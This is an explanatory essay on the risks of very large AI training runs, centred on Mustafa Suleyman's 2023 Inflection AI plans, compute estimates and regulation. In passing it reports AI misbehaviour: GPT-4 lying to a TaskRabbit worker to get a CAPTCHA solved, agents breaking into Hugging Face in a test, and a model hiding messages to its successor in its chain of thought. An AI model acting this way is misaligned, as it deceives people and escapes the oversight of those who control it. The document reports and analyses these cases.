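# Is it dangerous for a new AI lab to train models far larger than GPT-4?

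## How the size of a training run is measured and what could make one dangerous

In September 2023, Rob Wiblin, host of the podcast 80,000 Hours, put a listeners' question to Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI lab DeepMind who had since started another company, Inflection AI. Suleyman had just written a book arguing for buying time, yet within 18 months Inflection might do a training run 10 or 100 times larger than the one that produced GPT-4, the strongest language model at the time. Suleyman replied that he did not think a run of that scale was dangerous in itself.

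Whether it is dangerous for a new AI lab to train models far larger than GPT-4 depends on what "larger" means and which danger is meant. People who argue about AI training often specify neither.

### Counting the operations

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed set of calculations that use them to predict what comes next in a text. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The parameters start out random. In a training run, which lasts weeks or months, a cluster of chips processes a body of text, compares the model's predictions with what followed, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the predictions better.

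That stage, usually the longest, is pre-training. Reinforcement learning (RL) comes next. The model tries tasks such as fixing a bug or answering a mathematics question, often with tools like a web browser or a command line, and the training software makes whatever led to success more likely. In 2023 developers used RL mostly to make chatbots polite and helpful, but they now use it for much more. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first "reasoning models", which had learned through RL to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI development, finds that the best score on its index of model capability has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without such reasoning.

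The usual measure of a run's size is its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into it. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimals. For a language model a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens the model trains on, counting repeats. Epoch AI's *Estimation* derives the 6 by counting operations per parameter per token. Producing a guess takes 2 operations, one multiplication and one addition, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about 4 more. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, for example, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches the figure Epoch AI lists.

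Many newer models are "mixtures of experts", which use only part of the network to process each token. For these models, N is the number of active parameters. A model with a trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active, takes about as much compute per token as an ordinary model with 50 billion parameters.

Developers often don't publish N and D. Outsiders then estimate compute by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed which large runs reach in practice, typically 30 to 50%. For example, Epoch multiplied 2,500 chip-days by a peak of 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP per second and 30% utilisation to get 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP for ImageGPT, an OpenAI model from 2020. If the chips are also unknown, Epoch estimates compute from the model's test scores. When it tried this on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2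 on average.

A model "100 times larger" may have 100 times the parameters or may have taken 100 times the compute to train, and the two can differ greatly. If a developer raises both the parameters (N) and the training data (D) tenfold, the run takes 100 times the compute but the model is only 10 times larger. Raising both a hundredfold takes 10,000 times the compute. Suleyman himself pointed out in the interview that GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020, and that three years later people were getting similar abilities from models with 1.5 or 2 billion.

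In this debate, size usually means compute. It almost certainly meant compute in the question to Suleyman, which was about a training run and the supercomputer that Inflection was building. In AXRP's *37* (2024), an episode of a podcast on AI safety research, Jaime Sevilla of Epoch said he prefers this measure because scale is one of the best predictors of performance, and compute is the best way he and his colleagues have found to measure scale.

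### What more compute buys

Researchers can say rather precisely what a larger run will do to a model's average error. The two classic papers are by Kaplan and colleagues (2020) and Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), and Epoch AI, in *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, cites both as grounds for tracking compute at all. The researchers trained many models of different sizes and found that the error in predicting the next token falls along a smooth curve as parameters and data grow. Such curves go by the name of scaling laws. Hoffmann's team at DeepMind fitted this one:

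L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

L is the average error per token. The 1.69 is a floor that no model gets under, because text is never wholly predictable. The other two terms shrink as the model and its data grow. For 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens the formula gives about 1.94. Multiply both by ten, which makes the run 100 times larger, and L comes out at about 1.81. A hundredfold increase in compute thus removes about half of the error that training could still remove. (Later work disputes the constants but not the general shape.)

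Nobody can tell from an L of 1.81 what the model can do, because L is an average over all sorts of text, and a skill such as breaking into a server affects very few tokens. Performance on long tasks is even harder to predict. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish a 50-step task about 8% of the time, but at 99% per step it will finish about 60% of the time. A small, smooth gain in accuracy per step can therefore look like a sudden new ability on the whole task, which is what people care about.

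Within one family of models, developers can still extrapolate scores on some tests from smaller runs to larger ones. Epoch AI gives GPT-4's coding performance as an example. The size of a run predicts performance less reliably across families. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, had more pre-training data than any model before it, yet according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* assessors did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked its rivals' improvements in algorithms. To account for such differences, researchers also use the term effective compute, which means training compute adjusted for better algorithms, so that runs from 2023 and 2026 can be compared on one scale.

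Training compute is a decent guide to a model's general capability, but it doesn't reliably show whether the model will have a particular dangerous ability, so developers such as Anthropic also rely on tests before and during training.

### Four ways a run could do harm

A training run might do harm while it is going on, through the developer's own use of the model, through the model's release or theft, or by making competitors hurry. A precaution against one of these dangers may do nothing about the others.

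A model can do harm during training only if it can affect something outside the cluster. This is hard to picture in pre-training, where the software scores the model's next-token probabilities and then discards them. In RL training, however, the developer gives the model tools, sometimes including a network connection, and rewards it for getting results, so a way around the restrictions may earn the same reward as an honest solution. The danger depends more on the tools and how well the model is contained than on the number of FLOP, although a more capable model will be better at finding gaps in the containment. Suleyman made a similar distinction in 2023. He said that the abilities that should give people pause were autonomy and "recursive self-improvement", meaning a model that updates its own code and retrains itself, and that Inflection was working on neither.

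Internal deployment is a developer's own use of a model, before or without a public release. AI developers have good reason to use their best model to help build the next one. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* published an estimate that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, programs in which a model writes and runs code largely on its own, had recently been doubling about every month, measured at the prices outside customers pay. The following month, OpenAI announced its newest frontier model in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), a Russian-language news report, GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released to the public with a "high" rating for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. However strong that ability is, OpenAI's staff could use it before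 anyone else. A model used internally may write code that few people read closely, and may help train its own successor, before outsiders know it exists.

If a model is released or stolen, the danger comes from other people, and this was the route that worried Suleyman most. The most open kind of release is an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter, including the parts that make the model refuse dangerous requests. The developer cannot take such a model back. Someone who steals the parameters of a closed model gets much the same thing. A developer can instead keep the parameters and decide who may use the model, and for what. Anthropic did this in June 2026 with Claude Mythos 5, which it offered only to a limited group of trusted users, while the general public got Fable 5, the same underlying model with additional safeguards. Anthropic said this was because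 models of this class had "reached a threshold where they present significant risks".

Keeping a model closed delays wide access to its abilities, but for less time than Suleyman expected. In 2023 he was "pretty confident" that open models would stay two to three years behind the frontier for at least five years. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber ability. If that gap holds, anyone will be able to download a model with the same cyber abilities as a leading lab's next one about half a year later.

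A run can also do harm through its effect on rival labs, even if the model itself does nothing. When one lab announces a much larger run, its rivals may buy more chips, start sooner and test less. This effect is the hardest to measure, because nobody sees what the rivals would have done otherwise. Suleyman thought that Inflection's plans changed nobody's behaviour. Outsiders can, however, observe how close together the labs are. GPT-4 stayed at the top of Epoch AI's index for roughly a year after its release, and the next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. Leads that short give each lab a motive to hurry, but they don't show that any one run set off another.

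### Absolute and marginal risk

Two people can agree on all of this and still disagree about whether a run is dangerous, because one means absolute risk and the other means marginal risk. Absolute risk is the total chance of harm involving the model. Marginal risk is what the model adds to the harm already possible with existing models, search engines and textbooks.

Suleyman used the marginal standard when Wiblin asked him about Llama 2, an open-weight model that Meta had released that summer. He said one has to ask what "new risk" the release creates, given what is already on the open web, and he saw no material increase in the risk of catastrophe from Llama 2. Wiblin agreed but worried about the precedent, because models keep getting more powerful and a habit of releasing everything would carry over to models that are dangerous.

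Judging each training run only by its marginal risk, the risk it adds, can miss how risk accumulates. If ten labs each train a model slightly better than the last, each can truthfully say that its own run changed almost nothing, even though the total risk has grown. Marginal risk also depends on the baseline, which is partly the developer's choice. A developer will find a smaller marginal risk if it compares its new model with its rivals' models than if it compares it with a world without frontier models.

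There is little direct evidence on marginal risk. Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos asked US adults in June and again in September 2026 whether they had experienced cyber incidents, and found no detectable increase after the launch of Claude Fable 5. That is mildly reassuring about everyday harms such as fraud, but a poll cannot detect a small chance of a very large disaster, which is what most people worried about big training runs have in mind.

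### GPT-4 as the yardstick

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and participants in the debate have compared other training runs to it ever since, although OpenAI never published how much compute it used to train the model. Epoch AI estimates 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, based on second-hand reports about the chips and the length of the run. Epoch AI's notes on method use GPT-4 as the example of a "speculative" entry, a class whose 90% range extends to a factor of 31 in either direction. That range applies to the least certain of a model's recorded figures, so the compute estimate may be more certain than the range suggests, but any claim that a run was "20 times GPT-4" is still uncertain.

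Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI let an outside group, the Alignment Research Center, test early versions for autonomous replication, meaning the ability to acquire money and computing resources, copy itself to new servers and keep running without human help. This was an early attempt to test a frontier model for a danger that doesn't require a malicious person. The testers set the model up to run code, reason in steps and hand work to copies of itself, then tried it on component tasks such as planning a phishing attack on a particular person or installing a language model on a new server. In one case, GPT-4 told a worker on the website TaskRabbit that it had a vision impairment, so that the worker would solve a CAPTCHA for it. The testers nonetheless found it ineffective at replicating on its own. They didn't have the final version and gave the model no extra training for the task, so the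 result doesn't show what a determined user could have got out of it.

Eight days after GPT-4's release, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter. Its signatories, among them Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, asked all AI labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months, and asked governments to step in if the labs would not. No leading lab announced such a pause. It was also unclear whether "powerful" referred to compute or ability. A developer knows in advance how much compute it will use, but learns a model's ability for certain only by training it. Lawmakers who later wanted a clear trigger for regulation mostly chose compute.

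### How far the frontier has moved

GPT-4 is now far behind newer models. METR, a nonprofit that grew out of the team that ran the replication test, tracks each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-4's is about four minutes. METR (2026) used a new set of tasks to revise its estimates for versions of GPT-4 down by 35% and 57%, and finds that horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, using METR's data file, reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, or about 180 times GPT-4's. The error bars on that estimate run from 5.3 to 60.6 hours, and the horizon drops to about 70 minutes at a success rate of 80%.

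The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into a single score. According to Epoch AI, only the differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and 150 to GPT-5 (August 2025). It gives GPT-4 a score of 126, and in September 2026 it gave GPT-6 Astra 166. That 40-point gap is twice the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

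Epoch's index and METR's time horizon both show a very large change from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, but the size of that change is less certain. When Epoch launched the index, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. Opus 4.6 scores 29 points above GPT-4, which by that rule should make its time horizon about 55 times longer, while METR's figure is 180 times.

Training compute has grown less than many people expected. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had found 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, the level at which EU law imposes extra duties. Of these, 14 have an estimate above GPT-4's, and another eight have no numerical estimate. The largest known run, according to Epoch AI, is Grok 4's at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 24 times GPT-4's. Epoch also finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate a hundredfold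 increase takes a little under three years, so there should have been a run 100 times the size of GPT-4's by early 2026, but none is publicly known. There isn't enough public data to tell whether the growth of single runs has slowed recently or developers have stopped disclosing their size.

In 2023, nobody was known to have tried a training run ten times the size of GPT-4's. xAI passed that mark in February 2025 with Grok-3. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a middle projection of around 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP, about five times GPT-4, by the start of 2027, with a range of 10 to 80. A new lab that did a run ten times the size of GPT-4's now would be following others, and its run would probably add less risk than it would have in 2023.

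The absolute risk may not have fallen with it, because the same amount of compute now produces a more capable model. Google DeepMind's Gemma 4 31B, a small open-weight model from April 2026, scores 142 on Epoch AI's index, 16 points above GPT-4. With 31 billion parameters, it would have needed more than 110 trillion training tokens to match GPT-4's compute, by the formula C ≈ 6ND. That is about seven times as many as Llama 3.1 was trained on, so Gemma almost certainly used less compute than GPT-4. A developer who uses ten times GPT-4's compute today should therefore expect a considerably more capable model than Suleyman could have built with the same amount in 2023.

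## Inflection AI, 2023: a plan to train models up to 100 times larger than GPT-4

Suleyman started Inflection in 2022 with Reid Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn. By the summer of 2023 the company had about 40 employees and one product, a chatbot called Pi (for "personal intelligence") that offered conversation and emotional support. The company said in a press release, *Inflection AI announces $1.3 billion of funding* (2023), that it had raised a total of $1.525 billion from investors including Microsoft, Bill Gates and the chipmaker Nvidia. It was spending the money on a cluster of 22,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which it called the largest AI cluster in the world.

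Meanwhile, Suleyman was promoting *The Coming Wave*, a book in which he and Michael Bhaskar warned that AI might end in disaster and called for ways of "slowing down". In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin asked whether Inflection's planned run was speeding up a race that Suleyman himself wished weren't happening. Suleyman said he didn't think so, "for a number of reasons".

### The five premises of Suleyman's reply

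Some of the reasons came in that answer and others elsewhere in the hour. Taken apart, they are these:

1. The main threat is the spread of power to small groups and individuals, rather than the existence of capable models.
2. A much better chatbot is not dangerous as long as it lacks autonomy and cannot improve itself.
3. Other developers will build these models whether or not Inflection does.
4. A company that takes part can shape the rules.
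5. Larger models are easier to align, which here means getting them to behave as their developers intend.

Suleyman used these premises to argue both that the training run is not dangerous in itself and that Inflection was not speeding up a dangerous race. The first conclusion requires only the premise about autonomy, though it would help if large models were also easy to align. The second depends on what rivals would have done without Inflection. The premises about the spread of power and about shaping the rules don't settle either conclusion, and both could be true of a company that was speeding up the race.

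The premise about autonomy was probably right about the models of 2023. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has since called for a slower pace, takes the same view. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* quotes him as saying that those models could not act as agents "in any coherent way" and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. But Wiblin had asked about a model that didn't exist yet, and GPT-4's limits are weak evidence about a model trained with 100 times the compute.

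Autonomy is also easy to add later. Once a chatbot is pre-trained, its developer can give it tools and some further training for a small fraction of the original cost. Anyone who obtains the parameters can do the same. Suleyman himself thought it plausible that within two years a model could turn $100,000 into $1 million by running an online business with "minor human oversight". A person would register the company and manage the bank account, while the model devised a product, negotiated with a manufacturer and arranged delivery. That system would differ from an autonomous one only in needing a few human approvals, which a careless user could give without checking.

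In his reply, he said he saw no sign of a runaway "intelligence explosion", in which a model improves itself faster and faster, and he stood by "a decade timeframe" for models that might cause mass harm on their own. He used ten years to mean the medium term, too far off to date precisely, and he saw a "nontrivial percentage" chance of some kind of existential threat in that period. Two months earlier, Inflection AI had similarly written in *The precautionary principle* (2023) that, without guardrails and technical advances, an AI might within a decade quickly overtake people at "every conceivable cognitive task".

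Wiblin pointed out that ten years is not long if the problem is hard. Suleyman agreed, and said that ten times as many people should be working on misalignment, in which models pursue aims their developers did not intend. His agreement weakens his case for going ahead. If safety research needs most of the decade, anything that shortens that time is harmful, even if no single training run is dangerous.

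Suleyman's ten-year estimate now looks too long, at least for autonomy. Less than three years after the interview, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. He had named autonomy as one of the abilities that would make the "10-year event" likely to come sooner, and by that standard he should have shortened his estimate well before 2026. The break-in was not the mass harm he had in mind, though, and the ten years have not yet passed.

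His evidence that larger models are easier to align was weaker. He said that GPT-3 had a reputation for racist and toxic output, and that each jump in compute since then had made models easier to constrain. But developers had also learned to fine-tune models on human feedback over the same years, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. He also said that Pi resisted every known jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its restrictions). But Pi was then running on one of Inflection's smaller models. Inflection had also deliberately kept it from writing code or serving as a general-purpose tool, so its resistance to jailbreaks is, if anything, evidence that a narrow product is easier to control.

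A deeper objection is that a more capable model is better at producing whatever behaviour its trainers reward. A model that shares its developers' aims can look the same from the outside as one that has learned what they like to see. Suleyman thought the word "deception" was too anthropomorphic for this, but he called that point a technicality.

He said that "me not participating certainly doesn't reduce the likelihood that these models get developed." But Wiblin had asked about speed. Even if the models are certain to be built eventually, another well-funded lab competing for customers and engineers may cause them to be built sooner. Every lab can also make his argument about itself, so if it excuses one lab, it excuses them all. Researchers have since studied this problem with formal models of racing.

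Suleyman's position has some merit. H100s were scarce in 2023, and if Inflection had not bought its chips, another lab would probably have trained on them. Inflection dropped out of the race in March 2024, but xAI still passed ten times GPT-4's compute in February 2025, within the 18 months Suleyman had given for his own plan. Nobody can tell whether xAI would have done so later if Inflection had never raised its money.

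The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, used Inflection's forecast of models 100 times larger to illustrate how quickly frontier AI was growing and why governments should address it. At least one rival lab probably noticed the forecast too, though rivals may have ignored it.

A simpler weakness in the premise about the spread of power is that an ability can't spread until someone has created it. If open models trail the frontier by a roughly fixed lag, as Suleyman expected, a lab that advances the frontier by six months also gives everybody the same abilities six months sooner. Keeping the model closed, as Inflection did, makes little difference to this. Suleyman also called the misuse of centralised power "equally bad", and a single company with a model 100 times larger than GPT-4 would have had a good deal of that power.

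Inflection was one of seven companies that signed voluntary safety commitments at the White House in July 2023. Its model had taken about 4% of GPT-4's compute, so a company evidently didn't need an enormous training run to be included, although Inflection's funding and plans may have helped. The best evidence against the premise that insiders can shape the rules comes from Suleyman's own career. At DeepMind he spent years trying to bring in outside oversight. Google, which had bought DeepMind, announced an ethics board with nine independent members, but it collapsed within a week in a dispute over one of them. He and his colleagues also tried to turn DeepMind into a "global interest company", legally bound to consider everyone its decisions affected, but Google's parent company backed away from the idea. "Naturally, power doesn't want that," he said of the oversight. Few insiders have been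 better placed to secure it, and he did not get his employer to accept it.

Suleyman told Wiblin that regulation would make the real difference. He wanted governments to make several measures mandatory, starting with "scale audits", in which a developer would have to declare the size of its latest model. He also wanted a framework for harmful capabilities, such as coaching someone to build a biological weapon, and a ban on using models for electioneering. A scale audit alone would not show a regulator what a model can do, but it is cheap and would make it possible to check claims like "100 times larger". Suleyman volunteered his own company's figures so that people could work out what it would be able to train.

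### What 22,000 H100s could train

Suleyman said Inflection had 6,000 H100s in operation and would have 22,000 by December 2023, with 1,000 to 2,000 arriving each month. Three or four months at that pace would have brought the cluster to 14,000 at most, so the figures are consistent only if a very large batch was due at the end. The monthly pace he gave matches the company's earlier growth. The cluster had just over 3,500 chips in late June, according to Inflection AI's *Announcing our collaboration with NVIDIA and CoreWeave on MLPerf* (2023).

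Suppose, though, that all 22,000 arrived on time. An H100's peak is 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second when it calculates with 16-bit numbers, which agrees with the total of 22 exaFLOPS (2.2 × 10^19 per second) that the company gave in insideHPC's *22,000 GPUs* (2023). At 40% of that peak, and for 100 days of 86,400 seconds each, the run comes to:

22,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 × (100 × 86,400) ≈ 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP

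That is 3.6 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Larger runs would have taken the same cluster much longer:

| Size of run | 16-bit arithmetic | 8-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2.1 × 10^25 FLOP) | 28 days | 14 days |
| 10 times GPT-4 | about 280 days | about 140 days |
| 100 times GPT-4 | 7.6 years | 3.8 years |

If GPT-4's training compute is rounded to 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a training run with ten times as much compute would take about 270 days, and one with 100 times as much would still take over seven years.

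The right-hand column assumes that 8-bit arithmetic doubles the training speed. An H100 works twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but take up half the space, and Inflection used them for part of its training. The real gain is less than double because some calculations have to stay at higher precision and the chips spend just as much time waiting for data. With 8-bit arithmetic, a 100-day run would therefore reach at most about 7 times GPT-4.

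Most of the other assumptions also favour Inflection, namely that every chip is used for a single run, with none reserved for experiments or for answering Pi's users, and that there are no long breakdowns. The assumed 40% is the middle of the usual range, and 50% would raise the 100-day figure only to 4.5 times GPT-4. The estimate for GPT-4 is uncertain, but even with 8-bit arithmetic, a 100-day run on this cluster could reach 100 times GPT-4 only if that estimate were more than ten times too high.

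Inflection could have completed a training run ten times the size of GPT-4's by early 2025 if it had been willing to use its whole cluster for most of a year, but it could not have completed one 100 times the size. Even if all 22,000 chips had worked on one model from December 2023 until the 18 months ended in March 2025, the run would have been about 16 times the size of GPT-4's with 16-bit arithmetic, or 33 times in the best case with 8-bit arithmetic. Completing a run 100 times the size in 100 days would have taken more than 600,000 H100s. At $2 per chip-hour, a low price for 2023, it would have cost about $3 billion, twice what Inflection had raised in total.

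Suleyman said in the interview that Inflection, "with the compute that we have", would be 100 times larger than current frontier models. He may have meant effective compute, which counts gains from better algorithms, but for a 100-day run those gains would have had to supply a factor of 28. He may have been counting on chips that Inflection had not announced. Or the number may have started as a comparison with the company's own model, Inflection-1, though that is a guess and isn't what he said. Inflection-1 used 4% of GPT-4's compute, so 100 times as much would be 4 times GPT-4, about what the cluster could do in 100 days.

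He had been loose with such comparisons before. Tom's Hardware's *Startup Builds Supercomputer with 22,000 Nvidia's H100 Compute GPUs* quotes him as saying that the cluster was about three times more compute than OpenAI had used to train GPT-4. A cluster's speed is measured in FLOP per second, while the compute used to train a model is a total in FLOP, so one can't be three times the other. A commenter on LessWrong compared the mistake to confusing watts with watt-hours. The statement makes sense if a length of time is added, since the full cluster would do three times GPT-4's total in about 84 days.

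The commenter was replying to Nikola Jurkovic's August 2023 post, *Inflection.ai is a major AGI lab*. Jurkovic argued that people worried about AI should rank Inflection with OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta because of its chips, funding and plans. He had already seen the line about models 10 or 100 times larger, and noted that it was unclear whether "we" meant Inflection or humanity. His three estimates of the cluster's current speed differed by a factor of about 50. Another commenter pointed out that the highest was wrong because it assumed ten times too much speed per chip. Jurkovic was a careful outsider and Inflection disclosed more than most labs, so the spread and error in his estimates are a fair argument for scale audits.

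Jurkovic also thought Inflection put less effort into safety than its rivals. Its safety page did not mention catastrophic risk, and he found no employee on LinkedIn who was clearly working on safety. He guessed that fewer than five people were. LinkedIn is a poor source for this, as he more or less admitted, and the company had discussed containing very powerful systems in its July statement. Still, Inflection had about 40 people, so it can't have had a large safety team.

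### Inflection-2 and Inflection-2.5

Inflection finished its next model in November 2023. According to Inflection AI's *Inflection-2* (2023), the company trained it on 5,000 H100s, mixing 8-bit with more precise arithmetic, using about 10^25 FLOP. That is roughly half of GPT-4's compute. The figure is believable, because such a run would take 5,000 chips about two months by the 16-bit calculation above, or one month in the 8-bit best case. Inflection called the model the second most capable in the world, after GPT-4, based on benchmark scores it had compiled itself.

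The company still planned to grow. It looked forward to using "the full capacity" of the 22,000-chip cluster, and it invited engineers to join "as we scale 100x from here". A model trained with 100 times Inflection-2's compute would have used 10^27 FLOP, or 48 times as much as GPT-4. That was about half of what Suleyman had announced two months earlier, but still more than the cluster could provide. Maginative's *Inflection Unveils Inflection-2, Claims New AI Model Outperforms Rivals* quoted Suleyman as saying, "Fundamentally I'm building a business and it's extremely competitive."

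Inflection-2.5 followed on 7 March 2024. In *Inflection-2.5* (2024), Inflection AI claimed that the model reached more than 94% of GPT-4's average performance with 40% of its training compute. On Epoch AI's estimate, that is 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly less than Inflection-2. The 40% figure puzzled the programmer Simon Willison, who wrote in *8th March 2024* (2024) that he hadn't known GPT-4's compute was public. It wasn't, so Inflection must have relied on somebody's estimate, and the small difference in compute between its two models may mean nothing.

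Either way, the largest run that Inflection is known to have completed under Suleyman was about half the size of GPT-4's. He had planned runs about 20 to 200 times larger than that. In 2023, one of Jurkovic's commenters had suspected "a lot more limits and smoke" behind the company's announcements. Suleyman had also forecast that AI developers would be training models 1,000 times larger within three years. Those three years ended in September 2026, and the largest publicly known run is 24 times the size of GPT-4's.

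Inflection therefore never tested his opinion that the run would be safe. Inflection-2 and 2.5 caused no known disaster, but neither did GPT-4, which was larger.

### The safety policy and what it left out

Inflection wrote down how it would handle larger models. Before the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, the British government asked several leading developers to publish their policies in nine areas, a request it explained in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). The first area was "responsible capability scaling", meaning how a company manages risk as its models become more capable.

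Inflection AI's *Our Policy on Frontier Safety* is dated 30 October 2023, when Inflection-2 was probably still in training. The company promised a "disciplined, phased approach" in which it would scale up its models steadily and check that each step was safe. Most of the policy's details are about releasing models. A safety team independent of the product and technical teams would test every model, and failing the tests would "bar a model from launch". The standards the company named covered harmful information, hateful conduct and explicit content, among others. Outside specialists were looking into whether the models posed a biosecurity risk, and the company was expanding its testing for chemical, nuclear and radiological dangers.

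Inflection named no result that would make it stop training a model or put off the next, larger run. A model that failed every test would have stayed on the company's servers, but the policy didn't prevent staff from using it there or training its successor. This fits Suleyman's view that the danger comes from models spreading, but the policy does little if the model itself is dangerous. The "phases" are meaningless unless a bad result in one can delay the next. Other companies' policies had similar gaps at the time, though Anthropic had already published one that tied further scaling to tests and safeguards.

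Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risk of AI escaping human control, reviewed the other companies' policies and would have given all of them an F. In *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policies*, Soares (2023) objected that they all planned to keep scaling unless something went wrong. He wanted them to pause unless they could show a real need to continue. Inflection's policy arrived too late for his review. Matthew Gray, who had worked on the review with him, read the policy afterwards and commented that Inflection said the right things about testing and security but did not seem to be grappling with the risks of its own product. He argued that an AI specialising in human psychology might learn sooner than others how to hide things from its operators.

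Another commenter doubted that a companion chatbot would have much of an advantage, since any large model is trained on enormous numbers of books about people. Neither had experimental evidence, but Gray had found a weak point in the claim that Inflection's product was the safe one. Suleyman's reassurance was that Pi could only talk, and talking is how an AI would persuade or mislead people.

### Suleyman at Microsoft

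Inflection stopped being a frontier lab within weeks of releasing its last big model. In March 2024 Suleyman left for Microsoft, one of Inflection's investors, to run a new consumer AI division. Karén Simonyan, the third co-founder, became the division's chief scientist. The following month Jurkovic added a note to his post saying that because of the "breakup" he no longer expected Inflection to become a major lab.

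Microsoft's deal with OpenAI at first clearly limited what Suleyman could do at the company, according to Goldman and Kahn's *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* (2025). Microsoft renegotiated the deal, and in November 2025 it announced a superintelligence team led by Suleyman. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) reported that Simonyan and other leading researchers would move to the team.

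Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human performance. In 2023 Suleyman assured Wiblin that Inflection was "not trying to build a superintelligence", and he called the obsession with the idea a distraction that put policymakers off. His answer about the training run relied on that assurance, so it doesn't automatically apply to what he is doing now.

In *Toward Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) instead proposed restricting the kind of superintelligence that is built. He argued for systems that are superhuman in particular domains, and against one "that can endlessly improve and run away with itself", and wrote that AI must remain permanently subordinate to humanity. He told Semafor that accelerating at all costs would be "a crazy suicide mission". Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, reported that Microsoft would accept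 less capable models in exchange for human control.

This is more cautious in tone than the 2023 interview, but the plan itself is less cautious in one respect. At Inflection he avoided the risk of losing control by not working on autonomy or self-improvement, whereas at Microsoft he intends to build something much more powerful and keep it under control, which assumes that somebody will find a way to do so. In September 2026 he told Reuters that controlling a superintelligence would be the greatest challenge of the 21st century, according to Cyprus Mail's *Microsoft AI chief calls out Anthropic’s approach to AI consciousness* (2026).

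Suleyman still dislikes anthropomorphism, but he now uses that objection to make a different argument. In 2023 he used it to argue against worrying about models that deceive people and escape, whereas in the Reuters interview he used it to explain his worry about Anthropic, which trains its model Claude on texts that leave open whether it might be conscious or deserve moral consideration. He thinks a model that has learned to see itself this way will be harder to switch off, and he wants developers to remove all such speculation from training documents.

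He has also become more willing to describe models as doing things nobody asked for. In a CNBC interview that month, he discussed an incident in which OpenAI had found evidence of a model altering its own chain of thought, the working notes it writes while solving a problem, to leave messages for a future version of itself. He said nobody knew why, and called it "a pretty serious situation". Financial Express' *Microsoft AI chief backs slower development calls after OpenAI’s ‘Hugging Face’ incident* reports that he defended regulation and described the industry's debate about slowing down as responsible rather than alarmist.

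In 2023 Suleyman promised that when the time came to step back from autonomy and self-improvement, "then I will". In the two September 2026 interviews, as reported, he did not say that the time had come for Microsoft, or what would persuade him that it had.

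## Laws that use training compute as the trigger

A few weeks after Suleyman called for AI developers to declare the size of their models, President Joe Biden ordered the largest developers to do something similar. Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, set a compute threshold, which is an amount of training compute above which a developer takes on legal duties. The threshold was 10^26 FLOP, about five times GPT-4's training compute. The EU and three US states now have laws with their own thresholds.

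To see how these rules would apply to a risky training run, suppose that a new lab with no revenue plans a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP. That is nearly ten times GPT-4's training compute, and about the size of the smaller of the two runs in the listeners' question to Suleyman. On H100s at 40% of their peak speed and $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $280 million, less than a fifth of what Inflection had raised.

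### The rules without a revenue condition

Biden's order covered planned runs as well as current ones. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, summarises the requirements for companies above the threshold. The example lab would have had to tell the government about its plan, explain how it was protecting the model's parameters from theft, and hand over the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harmful things. Having no revenue would not have exempted it. But the order gave officials no power to forbid the run, however bad the test results were.

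President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, so the lab no longer has to report anything under it. The Biden administration had also issued the AI Diffusion Framework, a set of export rules, in its last days. The framework used the same 10^26 FLOP threshold to identify "controlled models" (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). The Trump administration dropped those rules too.

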